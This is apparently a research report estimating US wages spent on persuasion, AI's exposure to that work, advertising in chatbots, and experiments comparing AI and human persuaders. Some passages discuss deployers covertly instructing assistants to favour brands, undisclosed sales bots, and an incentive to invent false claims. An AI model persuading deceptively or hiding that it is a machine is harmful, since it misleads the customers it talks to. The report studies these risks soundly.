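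The 18 tasks listed for sales representatives also leave out driving, though about 61% of the representatives told O*NET that they spend time in an enclosed vehicle every day. If they spend a fifth of their paid hours driving, a weight of 0.36 should be 0.29, unless driving to a sales meeting counts as part of the persuasion. It arguably should count when estimating what an employer might save by using a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't need to travel.

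Classifying more than 18,000 tasks by hand would be tedious, but classifying a small number of them would provide most of the benefit. Bouquet and Sheffi found that the top 10% of tasks, about 850, accounted for 66% of the wage bill in their sample. On average, three tasks took up 31% of an occupation's work. A few people could independently classify the 850 biggest tasks in a week or two, then compare their answers.

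Language models could classify the task statements. Bouquet and Sheffi had one sort tasks into routine and non-routine, and into manual, cognitive and interpersonal. The resulting occupational profiles had an average employment-weighted correlation of 0.61 with an older set of measures. That is respectable, but persuasion is probably harder to classify, because many task statements describe a conversation but not its purpose.

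A simpler count, limited to the tasks that O*NET places under "Selling or Influencing Others", could easily miss some persuasion. Singulariki lists three intermediate activities under that heading: promoting products, services or programmes, selling them, and advocating for individual or community needs. These would cover most commercial persuasion, but advice on health and safety comes under a different general activity, so the count could leave out a cardiologist who spends ten minutes trying to get a patient to stop smoking.

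### A rough national estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of persuasion's share of wages based on O*NET tasks. The calculation below is a first attempt. It uses the May 2025 wage data and eight occupations or occupational groups that together cover all the jobs in the survey.

Only the weights for "other sales occupations" come from classifying a task list, and they assume that the sales representatives' 18 tasks are typical of insurance agents, estate agents and the rest of the group. The other weights are guesses about how much of the working time in each job goes to tasks that would fail if the other person weren't convinced.

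| Occupations | Wage bill ($ billion) | Low weight | Middle weight | High weight | Persuasion wages, middle case ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 145 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 36 |
| Other sales occupations, except cashiers | 490 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 176 |
| Managers | 1,617 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 243 |
| Business and financial specialists | 1,003 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 80 |
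| Lawyers | 140 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 35 |
| Teachers and other education staff | 615 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 31 |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 1,065 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53 |
| Everyone else | 5,773 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 115 |
| All occupations | 10,849 | | | | 770 |

Retail salespersons get lower weights than other sellers because they also stock shelves and take payments. In a 40-hour week, the middle weight for managers amounts to six hours of persuading, and the middle weight for "everyone else" amounts to just under 50 minutes.

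In the middle case, persuasion accounts for $770 billion of $10,849 billion in wages, or 7.1%. The low case gives $278 billion (2.6%) and the high case $1.48 trillion (13.7%). The low case lowers every weight and the high case raises every weight, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent. They may well not be independent, since a person with a broad idea of persuasion will tend to give every occupation a higher weight. A share between 5% and 10% seems easy to defend.

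Applying McCloskey and Klamer's weights for sales, management, teaching, law and health to the same table gives 26% of wages, even with a weight of zero for everyone else. The occupational categories match only approximately, but the result suggests that the estimate here is lower almost entirely because of the weights, rather than because the economy has changed since 1993.

Managers are again the biggest source of uncertainty. If the other weights stay at their middle values, moving the managers' weight from low to high raises the total from 5.6% to 9.3% of wages. Giving managers the old weight of 0.75 would raise it to 16%. Moving both sales weights from low to high raises the total only from 6.3% to 7.9%. The weight for "everyone else" has a larger effect, from 6.0% to 8.7%, because it applies to $5.8 trillion in wages. The most useful next step would therefore be to find out how managers,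 and people whose jobs have no obvious connection to persuasion, spend their time.

With the same middle weights, persuasion accounts for 5.8% of employment, equivalent to about 9 million full jobs, and 7.1% of wages. The wage share is higher mostly because managers have high salaries.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles* include 3.1 million cashiers in "Sales and Related Occupations", where they hold 23% of the jobs but earn only 14% of the wages. The table counts them under "everyone else" because most of their work is taking payments, although some do offer customers a loyalty card or a chocolate bar. The official sales category leaves out sales managers, who are counted under management, and fundraisers, who are counted under business and finance.

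Counting all wages in the official sales group as persuasion, and no others, would give 6.8% of wages, which is very close to the middle case. The match is a coincidence. Salespeople supply only about 28% of the persuasion wages in the middle case, so this method overcounts persuasion in sales by about as much as it leaves out in other occupations. These errors wouldn't cancel out in a country with more shops and fewer managers, or in an estimate for a single industry.

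### What the wage bill leaves out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers, so its figures exclude the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms. This matters more for persuasion than for most kinds of work, because many estate agents, insurance brokers, consultants and financial advisers work for themselves, and partners in law firms are often the people who bring in clients. The survey also excludes most farms and all private households.

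The survey counts commissions, tips and production bonuses as pay, so it captures most commissions. It misses those of self-employed agents because it doesn't cover those agents at all. It also leaves out overtime, other bonuses and the cost of benefits such as health insurance.

The wage bill is also too large because it counts part-time jobs as full-time. For most hourly jobs, the annual wage in the table is the hourly wage multiplied by 2,080 hours, a full working year. A retail salesperson who earns the average of $17.94 an hour and works 20 hours a week makes about $18,700 a year before tax, but the wage bill includes $37,310 for the job. Part-time work is common in shops, so the $145 billion for retail salespersons is probably a considerable overestimate. The total for all occupations is too high for the same reason, so this distorts the persuasion share less than the dollar amounts.

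Bought media are a larger omission. The data include the wages of advertising agency staff but not the price of a television slot or a search ad. If a company dismisses ten salespeople and spends their wages on online ads, its persuasion labour falls even though its demand for persuasion has not. An estimate of buyers' total spending on persuasion therefore has to add media spending without counting the agency staff twice.

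Finally, all these figures are for the United States. Multiplying 7.1% by the world's wages would assume that other countries have the same mix of jobs, pay gap between managers and everyone else, and share of self-employed workers. In countries where market traders and family shops do much of the selling, a survey of employers would miss most of it.

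## How much of this work AI can do, and what is already bought

American employers spend roughly $770 billion a year on wages for persuasion, according to the middle estimate from O*NET tasks. Not all of this work suits AI. For example, a chatbot can help a fundraiser research donors and write to them, but it is much less useful for meeting them over lunch.

In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chat assistant nearly tripled the share of readers who picked a sponsored book. This result makes it harder to defend treating persuasion as an obstacle to automation, as the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne did in *The Future of Employment* (2013), along with originality and manual dexterity. Their view was reasonable when no software could hold a decent sales conversation. Even then, they gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, so they evidently didn't think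 every job that involves persuasion was safe.

### Rubrics, usage logs and simulated workers

Economists usually estimate how much of this work AI can do by measuring exposure, or how much time AI could save. Exposure doesn't guarantee higher productivity or job losses (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, 2026). The three main ways of scoring exposure can also give very different results for the same task.

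The most common method uses a rubric. A language model, a worker or an expert reads a task description and a list of things AI can do, then grades how much of the task AI could handle. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues popularised this approach for language models, and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger have since updated it.

Two grades in the updated rubric make persuasion awkward to score. The lowest is for tasks that AI can't meaningfully help with, typically because they are very physical, "deeply emotional" or restricted by law. A grader could reasonably give this grade to a hospice fundraiser's talk with a bereaved family, although people have formed strong attachments to chatbots far weaker than today's. The second-highest is for tasks that AI can do almost entirely but that still need a human supervisor, for instance because the people involved expect one. A machine's ability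 to persuade customers depends largely on whether they trust it, so the grader has to guess at something that an estimate of persuasion needs to find out.

Some persuasion jobs score high on rubrics that measure exposure to AI. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), telemarketers rank fourth among all occupations, with a score of 0.90 out of 1. Weighting their tasks by time spent lowers the score to 0.86, which drops telemarketers out of the top 25.

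Observed use is a more conservative measure because it counts only tasks that people already bring to an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a version based on its own usage logs. In January 2026 it began to weight each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job. This measure can't distinguish tasks nobody has tried yet from tasks AI can't do. A task's importance can also differ from the time spent on it, as the sales representatives' score of 97 showed.

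The newest method, simulation, comes from Wan and colleagues. A language model plays a worker in an interview with a labour economist. It invents a job title, an employer and years of experience, describes the task, breaks it into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes. It then looks at an example of a chatbot helping with the task and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save on each step. The researchers run the simulation three times and use the median.

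One example is a restaurant host who takes reservations. Under the rubric, AI could save 80% to 100% of the time. In the simulation it saves less than 25%, because a chatbot without a connection to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or phone guests when a table comes free. Breaking the work into steps lets readers see where the two methods differ and challenge either one.

A simulated worker is only a language model's idea of a worker. Taking the median of three runs reduces the effect of an outlier, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as underestimating how long it takes to win over a nervous client.

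### What EconEvals found

EconEvals, a set of tests by Wan and colleagues, combines exposure estimates for O*NET's occupations with benchmarks that compare how well different models do the work.

To build the benchmarks, the researchers searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that match O*NET's detailed work activities. They found at least 50 suitable requests for 143 of the 2,087 activities and used a language model to write requests for the others. Another language model judges the answers. They estimate that writing the requests for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval, a similar benchmark from OpenAI that relies on human professionals.

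Models differed most on instructing or advising people, and least on activities such as keeping records. The choice of model may therefore matter more for sales than for record-keeping. But the judge is also a language model, and it evaluates only the pitch, not how customers respond to it. A sales email it rates highly won't necessarily sell anything.

The main exposure result is that AI could save substantial time (at least 25%) on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. With the rubric, the figure is 68.7%. An occupation can qualify if AI saves a quarter of the time on half of its tasks and none on the rest, which would be an eighth of its working time if all the tasks took equally long. The 46.6% figure is close to Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, but the two results are unrelated.

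Of the 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no Claude use. Wan and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website and apps, or one conversation in 40,000. People may well be doing some of these tasks with ChatGPT or with software that a company has built on Claude, so low use of Claude's website and apps doesn't necessarily mean low AI use. The measures agree fairly well on the 2,017 tasks with appreciable Claude use. The simulation predicted savings of at least a quarter on 73.3% of them, compared with just under 40% of all tasks.

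Wan and colleagues break the results down by broad occupational group, such as sales, but don't separate the persuasion in a salesperson's job from the paperwork. They do find that occupations in which speaking is important tend to have more tasks on which AI saves at least a quarter of the time (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation falls to 0.20 for tasks on which AI saves at least half of the time. Chatbots seem to save a little time on many tasks in these jobs, but a lot of time on few of them.

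The simulated workers often attributed their largest savings to drafting reports and emails or writing code. The most common obstacle they gave was physical work, but privacy rules, company systems that the chatbot couldn't reach and live interaction with people also limited its usefulness for many tasks. A fundraiser can use a chatbot to draft an appeal, but can't keep stopping to consult one while a donor is talking.

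However, live interaction is an obstacle only if the AI is helping a human persuader. If the AI makes the phone call itself, it also holds the conversation. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied chatbots and not more capable systems, and by late 2026 AI agents can send the email, update the customer database and answer the reply. For persuasion, their estimates are best read as how much a chatbot could have helped a human persuader around the end of 2025. We can infer little from them about how many persuaders an employer could do without.

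### From exposure to persuasion wages

Wan and colleagues have released their data for individual tasks, which someone could combine with persuasion weights. Until someone does, a rough calculation can show which assumptions matter. Suppose people spend a fifth of their persuading time preparing and writing messages and the rest talking. The table applies three guesses about AI to the $770 billion.

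| What AI could do | Share of persuasion work | Value at current wages |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the writing time, but hold no conversations | 10% | $77 billion |
| Halve the writing time and hold a quarter of the conversations | 30% | $231 billion |
| Do nine-tenths of the writing and hold three-quarters of the conversations | 78% | $601 billion |

Better writing alone can't raise the total above $154 billion, because writing is only a fifth of the work. Nearly all of the difference between the lowest and highest figures comes from conversations, where exposure scores are least informative.

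How much of the work AI can do also depends on who is persuading whom. A customer may not mind hearing about phone contracts from a machine, but an engineer who is thinking of resigning probably wants to hear from the boss. Managers account for $243 billion of the $770 billion, so if they kept doing all their own persuading, AI could take on at most $527 billion of the work, however good it became.

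These dollar amounts are what employers now pay people, not a forecast of what anyone will pay AI companies. They are also uncertain because the wage estimate is uncertain. Replacing the $770 billion with the estimate's low and high cases would change the $231 billion to between $83 billion and $443 billion.

### What people use Claude for

Usage data can show whether people are giving this work to AI. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed data in its Economic Index, which matches samples of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks.

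Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that what it calls business sales and outreach automation at least doubled its share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. The API is the service that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The category includes drafting cold emails, researching which companies might buy a product, adding details to customer records and producing material for sales teams.

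This growth may have started from a very low base. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Anthropic found the trend by looking for O*NET tasks whose share had at least doubled and that appeared at least 300 times, which is 0.03% of a sample of a million conversations. Selecting the fastest-growing tasks also doesn't show how quickly the average sales task is growing. And much of the listed work is preparation, such as finding out how many employees a company has, rather than persuasion, such as drafting a cold email.

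Where the growth occurred is perhaps more informative than its size. People who use Claude's website usually read the answer and decide what to do with it. API traffic is much more likely to run without a person checking each step, so a business that moves its outreach to the API may be sending messages that none of its staff have read.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced. Of the conversations that produced marketing content, 80% were for work. Email drafts were the main output of 7% of work conversations, behind documents and reports (20%) and explanations (9%). Recommendations made up 22% of the output of personal conversations.

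The same edition suggests that managers have not handed much of their persuading to Claude. They make up 7% of American employment, but management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers were 23% of respondents in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, so they do use Claude, but apparently for other parts of their work. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, many people mentioned building trust and managing staff. Even if they are wrong, that belief affects what they delegate today.

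Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that the company closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread through it, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is weak evidence that the agents are good at persuading. Demand for Anthropic's products was growing at the same time, which would raise sales per representative with or without agents. The agents may also have saved representatives time on contracts and reports, leaving them more time to persuade customers themselves.

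### What a chat log can't show

Suppose someone asks Claude to make an email to a customer "warmer but firmer". The email could be replying to a complaint, announcing a late delivery or trying to stop the customer cancelling a subscription. Only the last is clearly persuasion, but a program that sorts conversations by topic might treat all three much the same. Anthropic similarly says in the June edition that the type of output doesn't show what it is for.

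Another problem is that matching conversations to O*NET tasks identifies the occupation that normally does the task, which may not be the user's. A student who wants a catchy advert for a second-hand sofa may count as a marketing specialist.

Logs are even less informative about manipulation. An email warning that only four rooms are left at this price is deceptive if there are actually forty, and Claude usually has no way to check. Logs also don't show whether the user sent the email or whether it changed anybody's mind.

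Persuasion by the AI system itself is easy to overlook too. When a shopper asks an assistant which vacuum cleaner is quietest, the conversation looks like a request for product information, even if the deployer has told the assistant to favour one brand. Reading the deployer's instructions would often be enough to tell whether the assistant was trying to persuade. An AI company could count how many of its business customers instruct its models to sell, raise money or stop people from cancelling, and publish the totals without revealing anyone's conversations. Those totals would be more useful for estimating persuasion than another breakdown by occupation.

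Claude's users are also a small and unusual part of the market. Computer and mathematical work accounts for about 30% of Claude use but 4% of American jobs. A family deciding on a holiday is probably more likely to ask ChatGPT than Claude.

### How much of advertising is AI persuasion

Spending data avoid some of these problems, because advertisers have at least a general intention to persuade someone. The research firm WARC expects companies to spend $1.34 trillion on advertising worldwide in 2026, up 11.9%, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Social media accounts for $395 billion of this, search for $296 billion and retail media (ads that retailers sell on their own sites and apps) for $202 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together receive nearly 60% of spending outside China.

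How much of this counts as spending on AI persuasion depends on what the AI does. It can choose who sees an ad, write the ad or hold a conversation with the customer.

Choosing the audience is by far the biggest of these uses. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that by 2028 more than 70% of advertising spending will go through self-service platforms on which AI materially influences the buying, cost and results of ads. WARC forecasts total spending of $1.57 trillion that year, 70% of which is about $1.1 trillion. Not all of that should count as AI persuasion, because an algorithm may show a nappy advert to new parents instead of pensioners while a person came up with the photograph and slogan. Gartner distinguishes this kind of AI from the generative AI that writes ads.

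There is no comparable total for ads that AI has written. Such a total would be hard to interpret anyway, because writing is a small part of the cost of most campaigns. A company might pay $5 million to show an ad that AI wrote for $50.

Advertising inside AI conversations is still very small. The media company WPP Media measured it separately for the first time in June 2026, counting ads in chatbots and in Google's AI-written search results. It expected these ads to bring in about $5.1 billion in 2026, or 0.4% of all advertising revenue (SportzPower, *WPP Media upgrades global advertising outlook to $1.3 trillion*). That forecast is quite uncertain because a new channel has no past data to base one on, as AdExchanger (2026) notes.

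On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

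The $3 billion is a run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, so it is not what ChatGPT's ads earned in 2026. Assuming sales grew steadily between the announced figures, revenue for the year would be about $0.9 billion even if the Cyber Monday rate lasted until New Year. Most of WPP's $5.1 billion would then have to come from other companies, presumably Google most of all.

Even the $3 billion rate is about 0.2% of world advertising. It is less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while advertisers spend $1,395 a year per person in the United States across all media. It is also a small part of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI earns far more from people and businesses that pay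 for its models than from advertisers, though that could change if the growth continues.

A company that buys an ad in a chatbot may be paying only for a labelled box next to an answer, which is closer to a search ad than to persuasion by the chatbot itself. Early revenue also doesn't show that the ads work, since some of the first billion dollars probably came from companies testing them. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

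Shopping assistants and AI sales agents are harder to find in the accounts. Shoppers don't pay to use Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, so any extra sales it produces are counted in Walmart's ordinary sales. If a brand pays to appear in the chat, the payment is likely to count as retail media. A business that uses an AI agent to phone potential customers probably records the cost as software. The $5.1 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much persuasion companies already get from AI, and may miss the most conversational part of it.

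### Earlier arguments from spending

Before chatbots carried ads, people who worried about AI persuasion also pointed to advertising budgets. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes estimated that companies spent about $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. She guessed that governments and others spent tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, but had seen no reliable figures.

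Barnes used these numbers to ask whether anyone would pay to develop highly persuasive AI. She imagined a budget of $100 million, which is 0.025% of the digital advertising total. At $20 an hour, that budget would pay people to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI system and then report their opinions, giving developers plenty of data on what persuades people.

She also saw a weakness in the argument, which is that a rich industry doesn't necessarily become good at AI research. Drug companies had an obvious interest in predicting the shapes of proteins, but DeepMind, an AI company, built AlphaFold. This objection is now much weaker for advertising, since Alphabet and Meta, two of the largest sellers of ads, also develop advanced AI.

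In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for five years on, AI companions are free to use, and marketers pay the companies behind them to have the companions promote particular brands. In 2026, ChatGPT has a free version supported by advertising, but most people don't treat it as a romantic partner, and selling ad space is a much milder arrangement than paying for a companion's endorsement. Barnes was right that marketers would help fund free AI products, but it is too early to say whether their money will lead to the kind of influence she feared.

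In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) used similar figures to show how important persuasion is. They put world advertising spending at more than $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75% of world GDP, and political advertising spending before the 2020 US election at more than $14 billion. They also worried that if anyone could buy persuasion from a commercial AI provider, money might be enough to reach a large audience. Today a campaign or company also needs staff, volunteers or an agency, some of whom may refuse a job they find distasteful.

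Advertising spending has nearly doubled since the year the paper covers, if WARC's figures are comparable with the paper's. This supports the claim that buyers want a great deal of persuasion, but it is weaker evidence about how much they will want from AI, because most of an advertising budget buys attention.

### Adding wages and advertising together

The $770 billion in wages is for the United States alone, while the $1.34 trillion in advertising is worldwide, so the two shouldn't be added to get a single figure for spending on persuasion. The United States accounts for about $475 billion of the advertising, based on $1,395 per person and about 340 million people. The simple sum of wages and advertising for the country is then $1.245 trillion.

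Some of that counts the same money twice, as the table shows.

| Figure | Amount | Area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion wages, middle case | $770 billion | US | Includes some of the pay of people who sell and plan advertising |
| All advertising | About $475 billion | US | Its price covers part of that pay |
| All advertising | $1.34 trillion | World | Includes the American figure |
| Ads in chatbots and AI search | $5.1 billion | World | Part of all advertising |
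| ChatGPT ads | $3 billion run rate | World | Part of the ads in chatbots and AI search |

If a bicycle maker spends $100,000 on ads with a television station, the station might use $10,000 of it to pay the representative who sold the slots. If that representative spends 36% of the working day persuading, the wage estimate counts $3,600 of the pay, while the advertising estimate counts the full $100,000. Adding the two estimates gives $103,600, which counts $3,600 of the bicycle maker's spending twice.

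The overlap is probably modest for the country as a whole. If persuasion wages of this kind made up 5% to 10% of advertising spending, removing them would cut the total by $24 billion to $47 billion, leaving about $1.2 trillion. The persuasion weights affect the total far more. The simple sum is about $750 billion with the low wage estimate and nearly $2 trillion with the high one, so removing the overlap perfectly would do little to narrow the range.

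The more serious double counting involves AI. It would be wrong to add ChatGPT's $3 billion to WPP's $5.1 billion, or either figure to the world advertising total, because each larger figure already includes the smaller one. Similarly, the $231 billion of persuasion work that AI might take on is already part of the $770 billion in wages. If employers gave that work to AI, they would pay for AI instead of paying those wages.

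The switch could even make persuasion appear to shrink while it grows. For example, a company might replace ten telemarketers, who each earn $40,000 a year and spend three-quarters of their time persuading, with an AI service that costs $50,000 a year. Persuasion wages would fall by $300,000, advertising spending would stay the same, and software spending would rise by $50,000. If the service made five times as many calls as the telemarketers did, far more people would hear a sales pitch, but the combined total for wages and advertising would still fall. Measuring the increase would require counting the calls.

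## What a buyer gains from a machine persuader

How many sales calls or chats a company buys from an AI supplier depends on what each one adds to its profit. The most it would pay for one conversation is:

(conversion rate with the conversation − conversion rate without it) × profit per sale − running cost

Suppose 5% of an online shop's visitors buy something unaided, 6% buy after chatting with an AI assistant, and the average sale leaves $40 after the cost of the goods. The assistant produces one extra sale per 100 conversations, so each conversation is worth up to 0.01 × $40 = $0.40 to the shop. If running the model costs $0.05 a conversation, the shop would pay a supplier up to $0.35 on top of the running cost.

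The $0.35 is the most the shop would pay, and the price will probably be lower. If several suppliers offer equally good assistants, competition will push the price down towards the running cost, and the shop will keep most of the $0.35.

The conversion rate without the conversation is the hardest number to get. Multiplying the full 6% by $40 gives $2.40, which overstates the gain because five out of every six of those sales would have happened anyway. The gain also depends on what the assistant replaces. If a person already chats with customers, the assistant could sell slightly less than that person and still be worth buying for the wages it saves.

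The formula leaves out what happens after the sale. Suppose a regular customer is worth $100 a year in profit, and one conversation in 200 annoys a regular customer enough that they leave for good. That costs the shop $0.50 per conversation in the first year, which is more than the extra sales bring in. Many experiments end too early to detect this loss.

### The persuasion rate

A one-point rise in sales or turnout can come from a weak message that everybody saw or a powerful one that hardly anybody saw. To compare studies despite this, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, used the persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already persuaded:

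persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in behaviour between the two groups) ÷ (difference in the share who got the message × share not already persuaded)

Their example is a campaign that posts reminders to vote. Turnout is one percentage point higher in the group it targets than in the control group. But only 10% of the targeted group received a reminder, and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.5, or 50%.

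Their review covers field studies of advertising, campaigning and fundraising by people, including these:

| Message | Difference in behaviour (points) | Share who got the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three cards urging people to vote | 0.6 | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues for infrequent customers | 2.8 | 100% (assumed) | 4.2% |
| Doorstep appeal for an out-of-state charity | 4.6 | 41.7% | 11.0% |
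| Doorstep canvassing to get people to vote | 2.4 | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Phone calls to get people to vote | 5.1 | 73.7% | 20.4% |
| Charity letter with four free postcards | 20.6 | 100% (assumed) | 20.6% |
| Doorstep appeal for a university centre | 10.8 | 36.3% | 29.7% |

Where DellaVigna and Gentzkow had no data on who received or read a message, they assumed that everyone did, so those persuasion rates are lower bounds. Talking to people usually worked better than sending them mail, although the free postcards did as well as the phone calls. They also warn that the rate depends on the quality of the message, what the sender wants and what the audience already believes.

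On this scale, the imaginary shop's assistant has a persuasion rate of just over 1%. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chat assistant that pushed sponsored titles has a rate of 50%, with the search page as the baseline.

A message with a high persuasion rate may still be worth little to the buyer. The campaign that posted reminders persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded, but gained only one vote for every hundred people it targeted.

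### AI against expert persuaders

In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than some of the most skilled humans researchers can hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their analysis plans before collecting the data.

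In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI arguing for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

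| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 87 selected online workers | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |

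The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points for AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, still below the AI's effect.

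Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI conversations in their own experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching.)

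The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions, which are closer to what a buyer of persuasion wants. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a chat about something else did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

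The canvassers earned £140 an hour for taking part, so a ten-minute conversation costs about £23. That is far more than 6.6 pence, but nobody in the experiment could give more than £1, and real fundraisers ask for much more. The ratio between the two results is therefore more informative than the amounts, though it might differ if people were asked for £20 a month.

### Speed, length and accuracy

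The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This is a correlation, and slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims. But participants' ratings are consistent with the idea that making more claims made the AI more persuasive. When the AI was slowed down, their ratings of how strong its arguments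 were and how much they had learned fell almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were wrong. So a deployer with plenty of good evidence apparently gains nothing by inventing more, but one with a weak product might soon run out of true claims and have a reason to invent false ones.

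This also suggests that AI has less of an advantage on the telephone. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few customers will listen for that long. A telephone AI would still be much cheaper than a person, but it would have to persuade at about the same speed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the persuaders they recruited.

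Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI or a canvasser were no more generous with a new £1 bonus than the control group.

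How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the buyer wants. A shop that closes the sale during the chat loses nothing if the customer's enthusiasm later fades, unless the customer returns the goods. A political campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election wastes most of its money, though it could wait until the final week or talk to them again. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

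### Selling to real customers

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) measured sales rather than opinions or £1 donations, in a field experiment run before large language models were in commercial use. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call about renewing a loan from either a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

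At the time, this meant that a sales bot that disclosed it was a bot was worth about a fifth as much as one that didn't. The penalty for disclosure may well be smaller now. Even then, customers who had used AI before minded less, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a labelled written message is quite different from an unexpected phone call from a machine.

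An experiment at a large international online retailer provides better evidence on text chat. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the experiment, which ran in September and October 2023 with 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, or $0.274 per shopper, and the conversion rate by 1.31 percentage points from about 6%.

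This gain can be worth very little under the formula. At an assumed profit margin of 20%, $0.274 in sales yields 5.5 cents of profit, so a chatbot that cost 6 cents per shopper to run would lose money. With $40 of profit per sale, as in the imaginary shop, the same 1.31 points would be worth $0.52. The chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases, but the retailer would earn less per sale because its average order was only about $27.

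Some shoppers in the control group may have left because they were annoyed to find nobody there, so Fang and colleagues also compare the chatbot with human agents. The chatbot alone performed about as well as the human agents. A chatbot that could hand difficult cases to a person sold 11.5% more than human agents alone, although the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. One of the researchers worked for the retailer during the project, and two others consulted for it.

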